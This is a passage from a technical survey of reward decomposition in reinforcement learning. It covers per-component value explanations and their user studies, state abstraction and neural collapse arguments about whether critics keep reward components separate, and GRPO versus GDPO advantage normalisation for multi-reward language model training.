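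When Juozapaitis and colleagues applied the method to agents trained on Lunar Lander, they were surprised by how little the main objective mattered. The game gives 100 points for landing safely and takes away 100 for crashing. It also has shaping rewards, which guide the agent towards good behaviour before it has succeeded. Near the landing pad, the MSX for the choice between firing the main engine and doing nothing consisted mainly of the shaping rewards for low speed and for being close to the pad. The researchers had expected the crash penalty to dominate. They saw the same pattern at most other decision points.

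This did no harm in Lunar Lander, where approaching the pad slowly is a good way to land, and the agents landed safely and consistently. It would matter in a task where maximizing the shaping rewards sometimes requires different actions from achieving the real objective. A designer who knows which terms drive the decisions can look for such cases before they occur.

The charts also helped explain why a lander trained with HRA never learned to land and seemed to prefer crashing. In HRA, each head estimates its component's value as if the agent will pursue only that component. Shortly before one crash, the RDX showed that the agent chose to do nothing because it predicted larger penalties for fuel, speed and tilt if it fired an engine. The agent chose by adding up these values, so they explained its choice even though they were poor predictions of what would happen.

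### Influence when actions are continuous

An RDX compares two actions. An agent that can set its engines to any power has infinitely many alternatives to its chosen action, so MacGlashan and colleagues instead measure how much that action depends on each component. Ideally, they would measure the distance between the best action with the component and the best action without it, but finding the best action without it would require training a new agent for every component.

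Their practical measure, called influence, considers only the next small improvement to the policy. It compares the direction in which the full critic would push the agent's current action, ā, with the direction in which the critic would push it if component i were missing:

$$I_i(s) = \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_{a} Q(s,\bar a) - \nabla_{a} Q_{\neg i}(s,\bar a) \big\rVert_2$$

Here $Q_{\neg i}$ is the weighted sum of all the component values except i, and λ is the step size. The gradient, ∇, points in the direction that raises the value fastest as the action changes, and it is longer where the value rises more steeply. The double bars denote the length of the difference between the two gradients. A component's fractional influence is its influence divided by the total for all components.

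Since the two sums differ only by component i, the formula simplifies to $\lambda\,|w_i|\,\lVert\nabla_a Q_i(s,\bar a)\rVert_2$. Influence therefore measures how sensitive component i's value is to small changes in the action.

This is why a component can have a very large value but no influence. Suppose the lander also expects a bonus worth 80 for staying in operation, whatever throttle it chooses. If one more unit of throttle raises the landing value by 3 and lowers the fuel value by 1, the fractional influences are 75% for landing, 25% for fuel and 0 for the bonus. The bonus is also zero in an RDX, because 80 − 80 = 0. It would look important only in a chart of the component values for a single action.

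Fractional influence measures how sensitive each component's value is to small changes in the current action, relative to the other components, which is different from the component's share of the credit for that action. If the actor has found the throttle setting with the highest composite value, and that setting is not at the end of its range, the slopes of the components must cancel out. With only landing and fuel, each would then have exactly half of the influence, even if landing had done far more to determine the setting. With more components, none could have more than half.

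MacGlashan and colleagues plotted fractional influence over one run of the harder version of Bipedal Walker, in which a two-legged robot crosses a course with obstacles. The reward for moving forward had more influence than the penalty for falling at almost every step. The penalty had more influence when the robot was about to fall into a pit and when it reached an obstacle it could not get past. The researchers took the second case as a sign that the robot preferred standing still to falling, and suggested that it might need to explore more if the obstacle was passable.

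They also tracked each component's influence in Lunar Lander throughout training. The crash component had a large influence at first and a smaller one later, which suggests that the agent first learned to avoid crashing. The landing bonus mattered little early on, when the agent rarely earned it. The shaping rewards for position, angle and speed remained influential throughout, much as Juozapaitis and colleagues had found with a different algorithm and a different measure.

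### Using component values to find faults

Developers usually learn from an agent's score that it has failed, but the score gives them little information about the cause. MacGlashan and colleagues used SAC-D, their multi-head version of soft actor-critic, to find the causes of three problems.

The first concerned Lunar Lander's landing bonus. The researchers compared each component's predictions with the returns the agent later received. Most matched well, but the landing prediction stayed flat at the end of the episode, when it should have risen as the bonus came closer. The simulator did not give the bonus until many steps after touchdown. The lander's position and speed did not change during that delay, so the critic received the same input at every step, with no information about how soon the bonus would arrive.

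The team added an input that counted the steps since the lander had stopped moving. To test it, they collected 2,000 runs from a trained agent and fitted two new models of the landing return, one with the extra input and one without. They compared the models over the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings. Adding the input cut the typical error from 5.61 to 1.05 and raised the correlation between predicted and actual returns from 0.52 to almost 1. A single-head critic would have lacked the same input, but its error would have been harder to trace to the landing bonus.

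The second problem was the impossible positive predictions for the crash component. The researchers corrected them by capping the training target at zero and adding a penalty whenever a prediction rose above it:

$$y_{\text{crash}} = \min\big(0,\; r_{\text{crash}} + \gamma\,Q_{\text{crash}}(s',a')\big)$$

The predictions then stayed negative, which made them easier to interpret, but the agent performed no better. The problem was also worst in a deliberately difficult set-up, where the agent could learn from only its latest 20,000 steps of experience instead of the usual million.

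Juozapaitis and colleagues had seen much larger errors of this kind in their HRA lander, including huge positive values for the speed penalty. They traced these to Adam, a standard method for adjusting a network's weights, which produced small positive estimates early in training. Each estimate then became part of the target for earlier states, so the error grew. Such errors are easy to spot in a penalty component, whose value should never be positive, but harder to spot in a composite value, which can be positive or negative.

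The third problem was in Bipedal Walker. A robot that moves at random is much more likely to fall than to walk, so it learns about falling first. Early in training, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the predicted forward reward was close to zero. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that the penalty was keeping the robot still. To test this, they started the penalty at a hundredth of its normal weight and gradually restored it. The robots then made more forward progress early in training.

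The walking example is the strongest evidence of the three, because the diagnosis predicted which change would improve the agent's behaviour. But SAC-D eventually learned a good policy without that change. MacGlashan and colleagues chose familiar tasks to demonstrate an approach and did not test whether component values help developers solve problems faster.

### Do reward bars help people understand an agent?

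Researchers have mostly tested component values by showing people without AI expertise a bar for each component. Anderson and colleagues ran a laboratory study with 124 participants, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. An agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas of a map. At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted which area it would attack and then saw its choice.

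One group saw no explanation. A second saw reward bars for every action, a third saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the network's output, and a fourth saw both the bars and the maps. At the end, all participants described how the agent made decisions. The researchers scored the descriptions against four basic concepts, such as the agent's aim of maximising its score, with small adjustments for extra insights and errors.

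Only the group that saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers combined the groups, participants who saw reward bars scored higher than those who did not (p = 0.012). The corresponding difference for saliency maps was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

The explanations helped participants much less in predicting the agent's choices. No group improved over the session, and the best kind of explanation varied between decisions. At one decision, every participant who had seen only reward bars predicted wrongly, because the agent's choice depended on its own health and the bars did not make that clear. At three other decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. Some participants tried to use everything they had seen, while those without explanations relied on simple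 rules, such as expecting the agent to attack the weakest enemy. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

The reward bars helped some participants notice a fault in the agent's predictions, a benefit that the overall scores don't show. The agent predicted heavy penalties for damaging friendly units, although after training it attacked them only when it had no other option. It had learned with Sarsa, so its estimates still reflected the random attacks it made while exploring. Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed that the predicted penalties were unreasonably high. People with no AI training can therefore find a fault in an agent's component values, though most of those who saw the bars did not mention this one.

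Septon and colleagues tested a narrower skill, recognising what an agent has learned to prioritise. In two online studies, 127 participants judged highway agents and 159 judged Ms. Pac-Man agents. Each agent had a different reward. For example, one highway agent earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane. Participants saw each agent in several situations and judged which of two rewards it prioritised, or whether it was indifferent between them.

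Participants either did or did not see reward bars, and they saw either randomly sampled situations or ones in which the choice of action made a large difference to the agent's expected reward. Reward bars improved accuracy with both kinds of situation (p = 0.014 and p = 0.018 in the highway study, and p < 0.001 for both in the Ms. Pac-Man study). Using situations where the choice mattered more improved accuracy only in Ms. Pac-Man.

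The researchers acknowledge that the task favored the bars, because a chart of expected rewards nearly shows the answer. Participants without bars also watched short videos, while those with bars saw still images, so the two groups differed in more than the explanation. Participants who saw bars were more accurate than those who saw videos of important situations, but no more confident or satisfied. These ratings would therefore have been a poor measure of whether the explanation worked.

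An agent's expected rewards can differ from its priorities. One Ms. Pac-Man agent was trained with ghosts weighted a hundred times as heavily as ordinary pills, but a maze contains so many pills that the component values for the two were close. Among people who saw random situations, only 20% of those with bars recognised that ghosts mattered more, compared with 12% of those without. Among people who saw important situations, about 30% recognised this, with or without bars. The bars covered only the action the agent chose, so participants could not tell whether another action would have brought just as much reward from pills.

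### Adding time and splitting rewards afterwards

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that several research groups combine reward decomposition with other kinds of explanation. For example, *xSRL* (2024) gives users separate values for an agent's task and its risk in situations where the predicted risk is highest.

Other work adds the timing of rewards, which a component value conceals. A fuel penalty of −5 could be a small cost now or a large one much later. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* describes a method that estimates the expected reward from each component at each future step h, written $R_{h,c}$. Adding these up with the usual discount recovers the component value:

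$$Q_c(s,a) = \sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h R_{h,c}(s,a)$$

In practice, the method stops at a fixed number of steps. Ruggeri and colleagues tested it on a simulated taxi that uses one unit of fuel for every attempted move and has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic each time. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi was expected to collect its passenger after 4 or 5 steps and finish the trip after about 10. With 9 units, it was expected to refuel first and finish after 23 to 29 steps. The explanation showed the fuel level at which the policy switched plans, and that the direct trip carried a risk of running out of fuel around step 10, which a designer could reduce by increasing the penalty.

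The taxi's world is small enough to calculate the exact probabilities of events such as refuelling and running out of fuel. The estimates were very close to these on average, but some individual errors were much larger. For the probability of running out of fuel, the largest error averaged 0.17 for actions the taxi chose and 0.34 for actions it rejected. An explanation of why the taxi rejected a particular action could therefore be seriously wrong.

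Researchers can also obtain component values for an agent that was never built to estimate them. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a group of language models to answer questions about a trained controller. When a user asks about the controller's expected outcomes, one model rewrites the reward code to return each component separately. The system then runs the controller in a simulator from the chosen state and action, and records how much of each component the controller collects.

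One test of this method used a controller that pumps water between four tanks and has to keep two of them at target levels. Its reward penalises the error in each tank and sudden changes to the pumps. After one change of targets, the breakdown showed that the controller first reduced the error in the second tank and only later reduced both errors together. The controller needed no retraining, but the method needs a simulator that behaves like the real system.

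The language model's version of the reward code also has to be right. Kim and colleagues measured how often their system chose the correct type of explanation (97.5% of the time in the best case) and how reliably it wrote code for alternative controllers, but they did not report a separate error rate for splitting rewards. A developer can check that the components add up to the original reward at every step, but many splits would pass that test, including ones with misleading labels.

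These component values come from the simulator, so they show the results of the controller's behaviour, not how the controller represents those results internally. Two single-head agents that behaved the same way would produce the same chart, even if one merged the components into a single internal estimate and the other kept them separate.

In *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football*, Ide, Someya and colleagues (2026) calculated component values for human players, using data from 95 matches in Japan's J1 League to estimate the value of actions by all 22 players on the pitch. They used three reward components and set the weights by hand: the value of a shot (1), an adjustment for losing the ball without shooting (−0.5), and time with the ball in the attacking third of the pitch (0.2).

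In one situation, the highest-valued move for a player was backwards and to the right. When the researchers raised the weight on the attacking third from 0.2 to 1, the highest-valued move became forwards and to the right. The component values stayed fixed, and they describe how play continued in the recorded matches. The change therefore shows how sensitive the ranking is to the weights, not what a team would achieve by adopting the new priorities.

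There is still little evidence that the values measure good play. Across 20 teams, average values had only a weak positive correlation (0.29) with expected goals, a standard measure of the quality of a team's chances. Ide and colleagues also warn against relying on defenders' values, because the model's input lacks information such as the shape of the defensive line. A component value cannot reflect what the model cannot observe, as in the example of the waiting lander.

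### How far the explanations can be trusted

An agent can perform well even when its component values are inaccurate, because errors in different components can cancel out. If the lander's critic overestimated the landing value of an action by 2 and exaggerated the crash penalty by 2, the composite value and the agent's choice would stay the same, but the explanation would be wrong. Developers need to check each component separately by comparing it with measured returns or with limits that follow from the reward, as MacGlashan and colleagues did.

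Component values also reveal little about longer alternatives, because they hold only for the current policy. The value of a rejected action assumes that the agent takes it once and then returns to its usual behaviour. Suppose a delivery robot turns left, and its owner asks why it did not take the longer route to the right. An RDX compares turning left with turning right for a single step, after which the robot might turn round and take its usual route anyway, so it would not show how good the longer route is. Kim and colleagues' system can answer such questions by simulation. It can hold an alternative action for longer, such as keeping one pump at a fixed voltage for 200 seconds, or replace the whole policy with another.

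Someone must also divide the reward into parts that mean something to people. This is easy in Lunar Lander, where the program already computes the reward by adding named terms. A reward that is only a single score has no parts to separate. Even a valid split can be too coarse for the question. For instance, one component for all damage would not show whether a robot was avoiding people or furniture.

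How well component values explain a choice depends on how the agent makes it. An agent that adds up its component values and takes the action with the highest total uses those values directly. The connection is less direct in SAC-D, where a separate actor learns, perhaps imperfectly, to choose actions that the critic values highly.

This link is looser still in algorithms that train the actor mainly on observed returns. In PPO, the critic's estimate often serves largely as a baseline for judging whether the rewards that followed an action were better or worse than usual. In the extreme case where the advantage is the observed return minus this baseline, an error in the baseline makes learning noisier but does not change which actions training favours on average. The actor could therefore learn a good policy from the rewards even if the critic's component values were badly wrong. A PPO critic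 also usually estimates the value of states rather than actions, so it cannot supply an RDX or an influence score.

Recent evidence from language models shows that an agent's choices may not match the values it represents internally. Luo and Pan (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, studied three models acting in a grid world and a simulated online shop. A linear probe could read the relative values of the available actions from the models' hidden activity, even when a model preferred a worse action. The study concerned overall action values rather than separate reward components, and the models chose actions directly instead of learning from a separate critic. But an actor trained alongside a multi-head critic could have the same problem, and the critic's reward bars would then support an action that the actor did not take.

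## What does training on a summed reward force a network to keep?

Training changes a single-head critic's weights to shrink the squared difference between its output and a target, neither of which is split by reward component. As with the delivery robot's two possible trunks, a last layer that holds the component values $V_1$ and $V_2$, each with a weight of 1 in the value head, gives the same error as one that holds only their sum. The errors match on any data, so neither more data nor more accurate training favours one layer over the other.

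Many other layouts do equally well. The last layer could hold the sum $V_1+V_2$ and the difference $V_1-V_2$, and the head could give the difference a weight of 0. A linear probe could then recover both components exactly, since half the sum plus half the difference is $V_1$, but changing the difference would not affect the critic's estimate.

If trained critics tend towards one of these layouts, the cause must be something other than the error itself. It could be the task, the architecture, the way the optimiser searches, or an extra penalty or training objective.

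### Which states may share a representation

The error does rule out some layouts. A perfectly accurate critic cannot have identical hidden activity in two states with different values, because the value head would give both the same estimate. The theory of state abstraction formalizes this with a function φ, called an abstraction, that sorts states into groups the agent then treats as single states. According to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), a network's hidden features can be interpreted as an abstraction from which the remaining layers estimate value.

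The standard classification comes from Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*. The same three researchers summarise its five types in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*:

| Type | What states in one group must share |
|---|---|
| Model | The reward and next group to expect from each action |
| $Q^{\pi}$ | The Q-values of every policy |
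| $Q^*$ | The Q-values of the best policy |
| $a^*$ | The best action and its value |
| $\pi^*$ | The best action |

Each type permits at least as much merging as the one above it. Walsh and colleagues illustrate the lower three types with a small grid world. Its states record the agent's position, X and Y, and two other variables, Colour and Counter, which the agent can raise for a penalty. The penalty for raising Counter is always 1, so Counter's current value doesn't affect any Q-value, and the $Q^*$ type drops it. The penalty for raising Colour is larger when Colour is already high, so the $Q^*$ type has to keep Colour. The $a^*$ type drops Colour too, because raising it is never the best action. The $\pi^*$ type keeps only X, and an agent that plans with X alone can get a poor policy.

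For a critic that learns Q-values, the relevant type is $Q^*$:

$$\phi(s_1)=\phi(s_2)\;\Rightarrow\;Q^*(s_1,a)=Q^*(s_2,a)\ \text{ for every action } a$$

A state abstraction that compares only total action values can merge states whose reward components differ. Suppose that in one state going left is worth 8 − 3 and going right 6 − 4, while in another going left is worth 5 + 0 and going right 2 + 0. Both states have totals of 5 and 2, so the abstraction may merge them. Walsh and colleagues report that Q-learning on states merged this way still converges to a policy that is optimal in the original task. An agent can therefore lose the components entirely and do just as well on its composite reward. A critic that estimates only state values, as PPO's usually does, may merge even more states, because only one total per state has to match.

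A network trained on a summed reward may merge the reward components, but it doesn't have to. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, note that a network trained to map inputs to Q-values can learn a $Q^*$ abstraction as a by-product. Any finer representation, including a copy of the whole input, also keeps the information needed to compute those values. The theory gives the minimum that an accurate critic must keep, and actual critics may keep far more.

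Some training objectives raise this minimum. *Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines an abstraction that merges states only if they have the same distribution of returns under a given policy. A crowded loading bay where the delivery robot occasionally has a heavily penalized collision would therefore stay separate from a quiet corridor with the same average return. But the distribution only covers the total return, so two states could have the same distribution but different reward components.

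Other agents learn to predict their own next hidden representation, z′. Ni and colleagues prove that if such an agent predicts z′ correctly and its Q-values are exact, its representation also determines the expected immediate reward:

$$R(z,a) = Q(z,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(z',a')\big]$$

Training on a summed reward requires the network's representation to reflect when the total reward arrives, but not which components make it up.

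Merging states causes a problem if the reward later changes, because once two states produce identical activity in a layer, no new value head on that layer can give them different values. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a related failure in simulated combination locks. An agent given a value-preserving abstraction built from one lock learned no faster than a baseline agent on locks with different optimal policies.

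### What favours keeping the components apart

Reward components often depend on different parts of the input. A robot's parcel value may depend on the parcels in reach, and its energy value on the battery. Until the network has added the two, it must carry enough information to work out both contributions to the total. This does not imply that any layer holds the two component values themselves.

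Suppose an agent pays one penalty equal to the square of its east–west distance x from a target, and another equal to the square of its north–south distance y. The two penalties depend on entirely different inputs. A network could square x and y separately and add the results. It could also measure the distances along diagonals, since

$$x^2 + y^2 = \tfrac12\big[(x+y)^2 + (x-y)^2\big]$$

The squared diagonal terms are 16 and 4 both at x = 3, y = 1 and at x = 1, y = 3, and half their sum is the total penalty, 10. A layer that holds only these two numbers therefore gives the right total at both points, but no probe could recover from it whether the penalties are 9 and 1 or 1 and 9.

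The shortcut in this example relies on an unusual symmetry that most pairs of components lack, so training seems likely to produce separate calculations in many cases where components have separate inputs. This is a conjecture about how networks learn, and the loss does not guarantee it.

Components that arrive at different times should also be easier to keep separate. Suppose an agent receives a reward for a parcel in 2 steps and a penalty for energy use in 20. Once the parcel reward has arrived, the correct composite value is the energy value alone. An accurate critic must therefore be able to output each component by itself in some states, even though its designer never asked for separate estimates. It is again conjecture whether the critic reuses those calculations and adds the results in states where both components are still to come. A large network could instead learn a different calculation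 for each kind of state.

Part of the argument can be proved for agents that predict their next representation. Without discounting, a state A that brings +8 now and −3 on the next step has the same value, 5, as a state B that brings +5 now and nothing later. A result from Ni and colleagues implies that the agent's representation must still distinguish the two states, because their expected immediate rewards are 8 and 5. If A's +8 and −3 arrived on the same step, both states would bring 5 immediately and the agent could merge them.

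Training the actor can also force the network to keep information that the critic doesn't need. When actor and critic share a trunk, its last layer has to distinguish states that require different actions, even if their values are equal. A state with many parcels and many obstacles will often require different actions from one with few of either, so the trunk will often separate them, but it can do this without encoding parcels and damage as values.

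### What favours merging them

If one component is always a fixed multiple of another, there is nothing to keep apart. With $V_2 = -0.2\,V_1$, the total is $0.8\,V_1$, and a network that knows the total also knows both components. When components merely tend to rise and fall together, the total still gives a good estimate of each. For two components with equal variance and correlation ρ, the share of one component's variance that a linear probe can predict from the total alone is

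$$R^2 = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

If two components have equal variance, their sum explains 95% of the variance in each when their correlation is 0.9, and 50% when they are uncorrelated. A fully merged critic would therefore seem to contain a fair amount of information about each component, and separating nearly redundant components has little benefit for training.

Weight decay, a common addition to the loss that penalises large weights, creates a more general pressure. In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict one, two or three quantities, using six datasets that covered simulated robots, driving and the ages of people in photographs. During training, the last layer's activity collapsed onto as many dimensions as there were quantities to predict. With a single target, such as a car's speed, the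 activity lay close to a line. A small amount of weight decay was enough to produce this collapse, which did not occur without it.

They explain the result with a simplified model in which the last layer's activity can take any value, subject to a penalty on its size. In the loading bay, the robot's component values are 8 and −3. If the value head gives both numbers a weight of 1, the activity (8, −3) produces 5, but so does (2.5, 2.5), which is smaller, with a sum of squares of 12.5 instead of 73. In the corridor, where the component values are 5 and 0, the smallest activity that produces 5 is also (2.5, 2.5). The penalty therefore removes any part of the activity that does not affect the output, including the difference between these two states.

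The model leaves out the earlier layers, which have to calculate the activity from the input. In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) measured those layers too. For a network with t targets, they calculated how much of each layer's variation lay outside its t most active directions. In eight-layer networks and larger image networks, this share was small in the last layer and several others near the output. They also found that this required weight decay.

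Rangamani and Unal also studied targets that are partly redundant. One dataset contains four measurements of how long the same computation takes on a graphics processor, and these are so closely related that one dimension should nearly cover them. Collapsed networks learned this lower dimension instead of a separate dimension for each target. By the same reasoning, a multi-head critic whose reward components always occur together could compute all its outputs from one internal quantity.

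Both studies trained networks on fixed examples, so it is a conjecture that critics behave the same way. A critic's targets shift as the policy improves, and a critic trained without weight decay lacks the condition that both studies found necessary. The number of outputs also matters. For a Q-network with one output for each of four actions, the same result would imply a collapse to about four dimensions, which could still hold some information about components. A trunk shared with an actor must support even more outputs.

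Collapse is also rarely complete. A direction that accounts for a thousandth of a layer's variation may still track the damage value closely, and a linear probe can detect it by giving it a large weight. A nearly one-dimensional layer therefore probably contributes little besides the total to the output, but it may hold components that a probe can read.

Merging seems most likely in late layers, because the network must produce the total by the end and the separate components are not needed after that. If a layer no longer distinguishes two states, later layers that receive only its output cannot recover the difference. Limited capacity should also make merging more likely. In the extreme case, where the last layer has a single unit, an accurate critic can hold only the total there, or a rescaled version of it. With two or more units, the components need not merge, and the idea that smaller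 networks merge them sooner is conjecture.

### Why the total cannot reveal the split

Suppose someone wants to recover the components from a trained critic without access to the reward code. The totals do not contain enough information. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ fit them, then for any function g of the state, so do $V_1+g$ and $V_2-g$:

$$\big(V_1(s)+g(s)\big) + \big(V_2(s)-g(s)\big) = V_1(s)+V_2(s)$$

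The function g can be different in every state. It can move all the value into one component or swap the two. The ten-headed DQN in the fruit-collecting experiment was equally unconstrained, because it learned only from the error in the sum.

The same problem applies to individual rewards. Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, give two useless ways to divide any reward into n parts that still add up to it at every step. One gives each part an equal share, and the other assigns the whole reward to one part and nothing to the rest.

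An observer with more information can split the total value into its components. If the same policy in the same state is worth 5 when both components have a weight of 1, and 2 when damage counts double, then subtraction gives a damage value of −3 and a parcel value of 8. A researcher with the reward code already knows how the components are defined, so a linear probe tests for a split that somebody has chosen rather than discovering one.

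### Learning a split with an extra assumption

Grimm and Singh tried to find a useful split automatically by adding an assumption: an agent should be able to collect each part of the reward without collecting the others. Their network takes in a state and divides its reward into n shares between 0 and 1, which add up to 1. For each share, a separate agent learns a policy that pursues only that part of the reward. Writing $U_i^{\pi_j}$ for the value of reward i to an agent that is pursuing reward j, the system adjusts the shares to increase

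$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i U_i^{\pi_i} - \sum_{i \neq j} U_i^{\pi_j}\Big]$$

The first sum is high when each agent obtains a lot of its own reward, so it discourages splits with empty parts. Subtracting the second sum penalises splits in which an agent pursuing one part of the reward also obtains another by accident.

Grimm and Singh tried this in a five-by-five grid with a reward in each corner. Reaching a corner sent the agent to a random square. With two learned rewards, the system divided the grid into halves, and with four it could give each corner its own reward, but training did not always produce that separation. They show three runs, chosen to illustrate how early training can go wrong. One run put all four corners into a single learned reward, another put three together and left one alone, and the third separated all four.

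The score J distinguished these outcomes, rising steadily only in the run that separated all four corners. The failures began when one learned reward became almost empty before its agent had learned to collect anything. Grimm and Singh made this rarer by giving extra weight to the reward whose agent was least successful at collecting it. In their main experiments, they also learned four splits each time and kept the one with the highest J.

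On the Atari games Assault, Pacman and Seaquest, the method mostly divided the reward by location, so each learned part came from a different region of the screen. It also assigned nearly all of any given reward to a single part. On a scale from 0 (an even division) to 1 (one part receives everything), the averages ranged from 0.94 to 0.995.

Dividing a reward by location is reasonable for fruit in different corners, but many of the components designers use are not tied to separate places. A robot moving forward makes progress and uses energy at the same time, so an agent cannot earn the progress reward without the energy penalty. Grimm and Singh's method also cannot represent components of opposite sign. Each part is a share of the total between 0 and 1, so a reward of 5 can become 3 and 2 but not 8 and −3. If a gain of 1 and a penalty of 1 cancel on some step, every part is 0 there. The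 score can identify the best split by their criterion, but a different criterion could favour another split that fits the totals equally well.

### Merging rewards before the network changes

In much of the training of language models, there is no critic whose hidden layers could keep the components apart. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, samples a group of answers to the same question and compares their rewards. With several rewards, the usual practice is to add them up first. An answer's advantage is then its total $s_j$ minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

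$$A_j = \frac{s_j - \operatorname{mean}(s)}{\operatorname{std}(s)}$$

The calculation can lose information twice, once when it adds the rewards and again when it divides by the standard deviation. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show this with groups of two answers and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, such as one for correctness and one for format. Suppose the totals in one group are 0 and 1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. In another group, one answer earns both rewards and the other earns neither, so the totals are 2 and 0. The average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are again 0.71 and −0.71. GRPO therefore encourages the answer that earned both rewards exactly as strongly as the answer that earned only one.

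The proposed alternative, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding the results. In the group with totals of 0 and 2, each reward contributes −0.71 to the first answer and 0.71 to the second, so the advantages are −1.41 and 1.41. In the group with totals of 0 and 1, one reward is the same for both answers and contributes nothing, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71.

| Totals in the group | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
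|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |

GDPO then rescales the results across the whole training batch, which keeps their size stable but does not merge groups that were distinct.

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRL* that if all but one of the answers in a group are held fixed, GRPO gives the remaining answer the same advantage for any two combinations of rewards with the same weighted total. This follows because the group's average and standard deviation depend on that answer only through its total. The result holds whether the rewards are 0 or 1 or can take any value in between.

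Normalising each reward before summing generally breaks this tie. Suppose one of four answers is correct but badly formatted, two are well formatted but wrong, and the last is neither correct nor well formatted. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so GRPO gives the first three answers an advantage of 0.5 each. GDPO gives the correct answer 0.63 and the two well-formatted ones 0.37 each, because correctness was rarer in the group than good formatting.

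GDPO still reduces each answer to one number, so it must also treat some different combinations of rewards alike. Liu and colleagues give the example of a group of three answers, two of which earn only the first reward and one only the second. GRPO gives all three an advantage of 0. With equal weights, GDPO does too, although Liu and colleagues say it would not. GDPO gives each answer a non-zero advantage for each reward, but the second reward is present exactly when the first is absent, so the two advantages are equal in size and opposite in sign, and they add up to 0.

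Normalising each reward separately also changes their relative weights, which GCR-PPO avoids by scaling all of them by one shared spread. Under GDPO, a reward that few answers earn counts for more than one that about half of them earn. This may be desirable for language models, since the rarer reward is often harder and more important, but it changes the objective as well as the amount of detail in the training signal.

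### What separate normalisation achieved

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on three kinds of task. In one, small models learned to call external tools, with rewards for correct calls and for the required format. Averaged over five runs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. Its output had the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. With a model twice the size, GDPO led by 1.7 percentage points on accuracy and 0.6 on format.

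They also tested GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. This version distinguishes totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2, so it should have helped if merged advantages were the whole problem. Instead, accuracy was slightly lower than with ordinary GRPO, and none of the model's answers had the correct format. The number of distinct advantages therefore cannot fully explain why GDPO does better. How GDPO balances the rewards may matter as much.

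In mathematics, models were rewarded for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). GDPO's largest gain over GRPO was with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME, a difficult competition, where accuracy was 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. GDPO also produced fewer answers over the limit, 6.5% compared with 10.8% for GRPO. Before training, the model scored 29.8%, but 91.5% of its answers were over the limit, so GDPO shortened the answers with almost no loss of accuracy. GDPO's advantage was less consistent for larger models. With 7 billion parameters, GRPO was slightly more accurate on two of the five tests, although GDPO kept more answers within the limit on all five.

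With both methods, models learned the easy reward, length, first. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached nearly full marks for length within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Reducing the weight on length to three-quarters or half had little effect on how often the 7-billion-parameter model's answers ran over the limit. Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct worked better. With this change, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The designer gained control by making the length reward depend on correctness, which made the two components less separate.

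Ye and colleagues found a much larger difference when training a 3-billion-parameter model to describe images. Their rewards measured whether a description was accurate, how much of a reference description it covered, and how well it was written. Normalising the rewards separately raised a score for correctness and completeness from 43.3 to 52.0. Adding them before normalising lowered it to 38.0, and the model also scored lower on two other tests than it had before training. They attribute these declines to GRPO's difficulty in learning from several rewards that behave differently. The comparison covers only one model and one set of weights, but it shows that whether training helps can depend on whether the rewards are normalised before or after they are added.

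All of this concerns the signal that trains the model. Leaving aside the limits that these methods place on each step, an answer $o_j$ to a question q changes the model's weights θ in proportion to

$$A_j\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_j \mid q)$$

The advantage scales the change to the model's weights and determines whether the answer becomes more or less likely, while the gradient, which depends on the answer's text, sets the direction of the change. A correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format can therefore have the same advantage but change the weights differently. Over many questions, a model could learn to recognise correctness and format separately, even though each update combines their rewards into one number. GDPO's updates also combine the rewards, and its better scores measure only the model's output, so they are not evidence that the model represents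 the rewards separately.

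## What has been found inside agents with a single value head?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested directly whether a critic trained only on a composite reward also represents the expected return from each component. In related work, researchers have edited the states a critic evaluates, traced goals through game-playing agents, and found estimates of success inside language models.

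### Probing for component values

The experimenter starts with a trained agent whose reward code can output each component separately, and records every layer's activity and each component's return over many episodes. A single return depends partly on chance. If the simulator can restart from a saved state, the experimenter can run the agent from that state several times and average each component's returns to better estimate its value, $V_c$.

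The next step is to fit a linear probe for each component in each layer:

$$\hat V_c(s) = w_c \cdot h_\ell(s) + b_c$$

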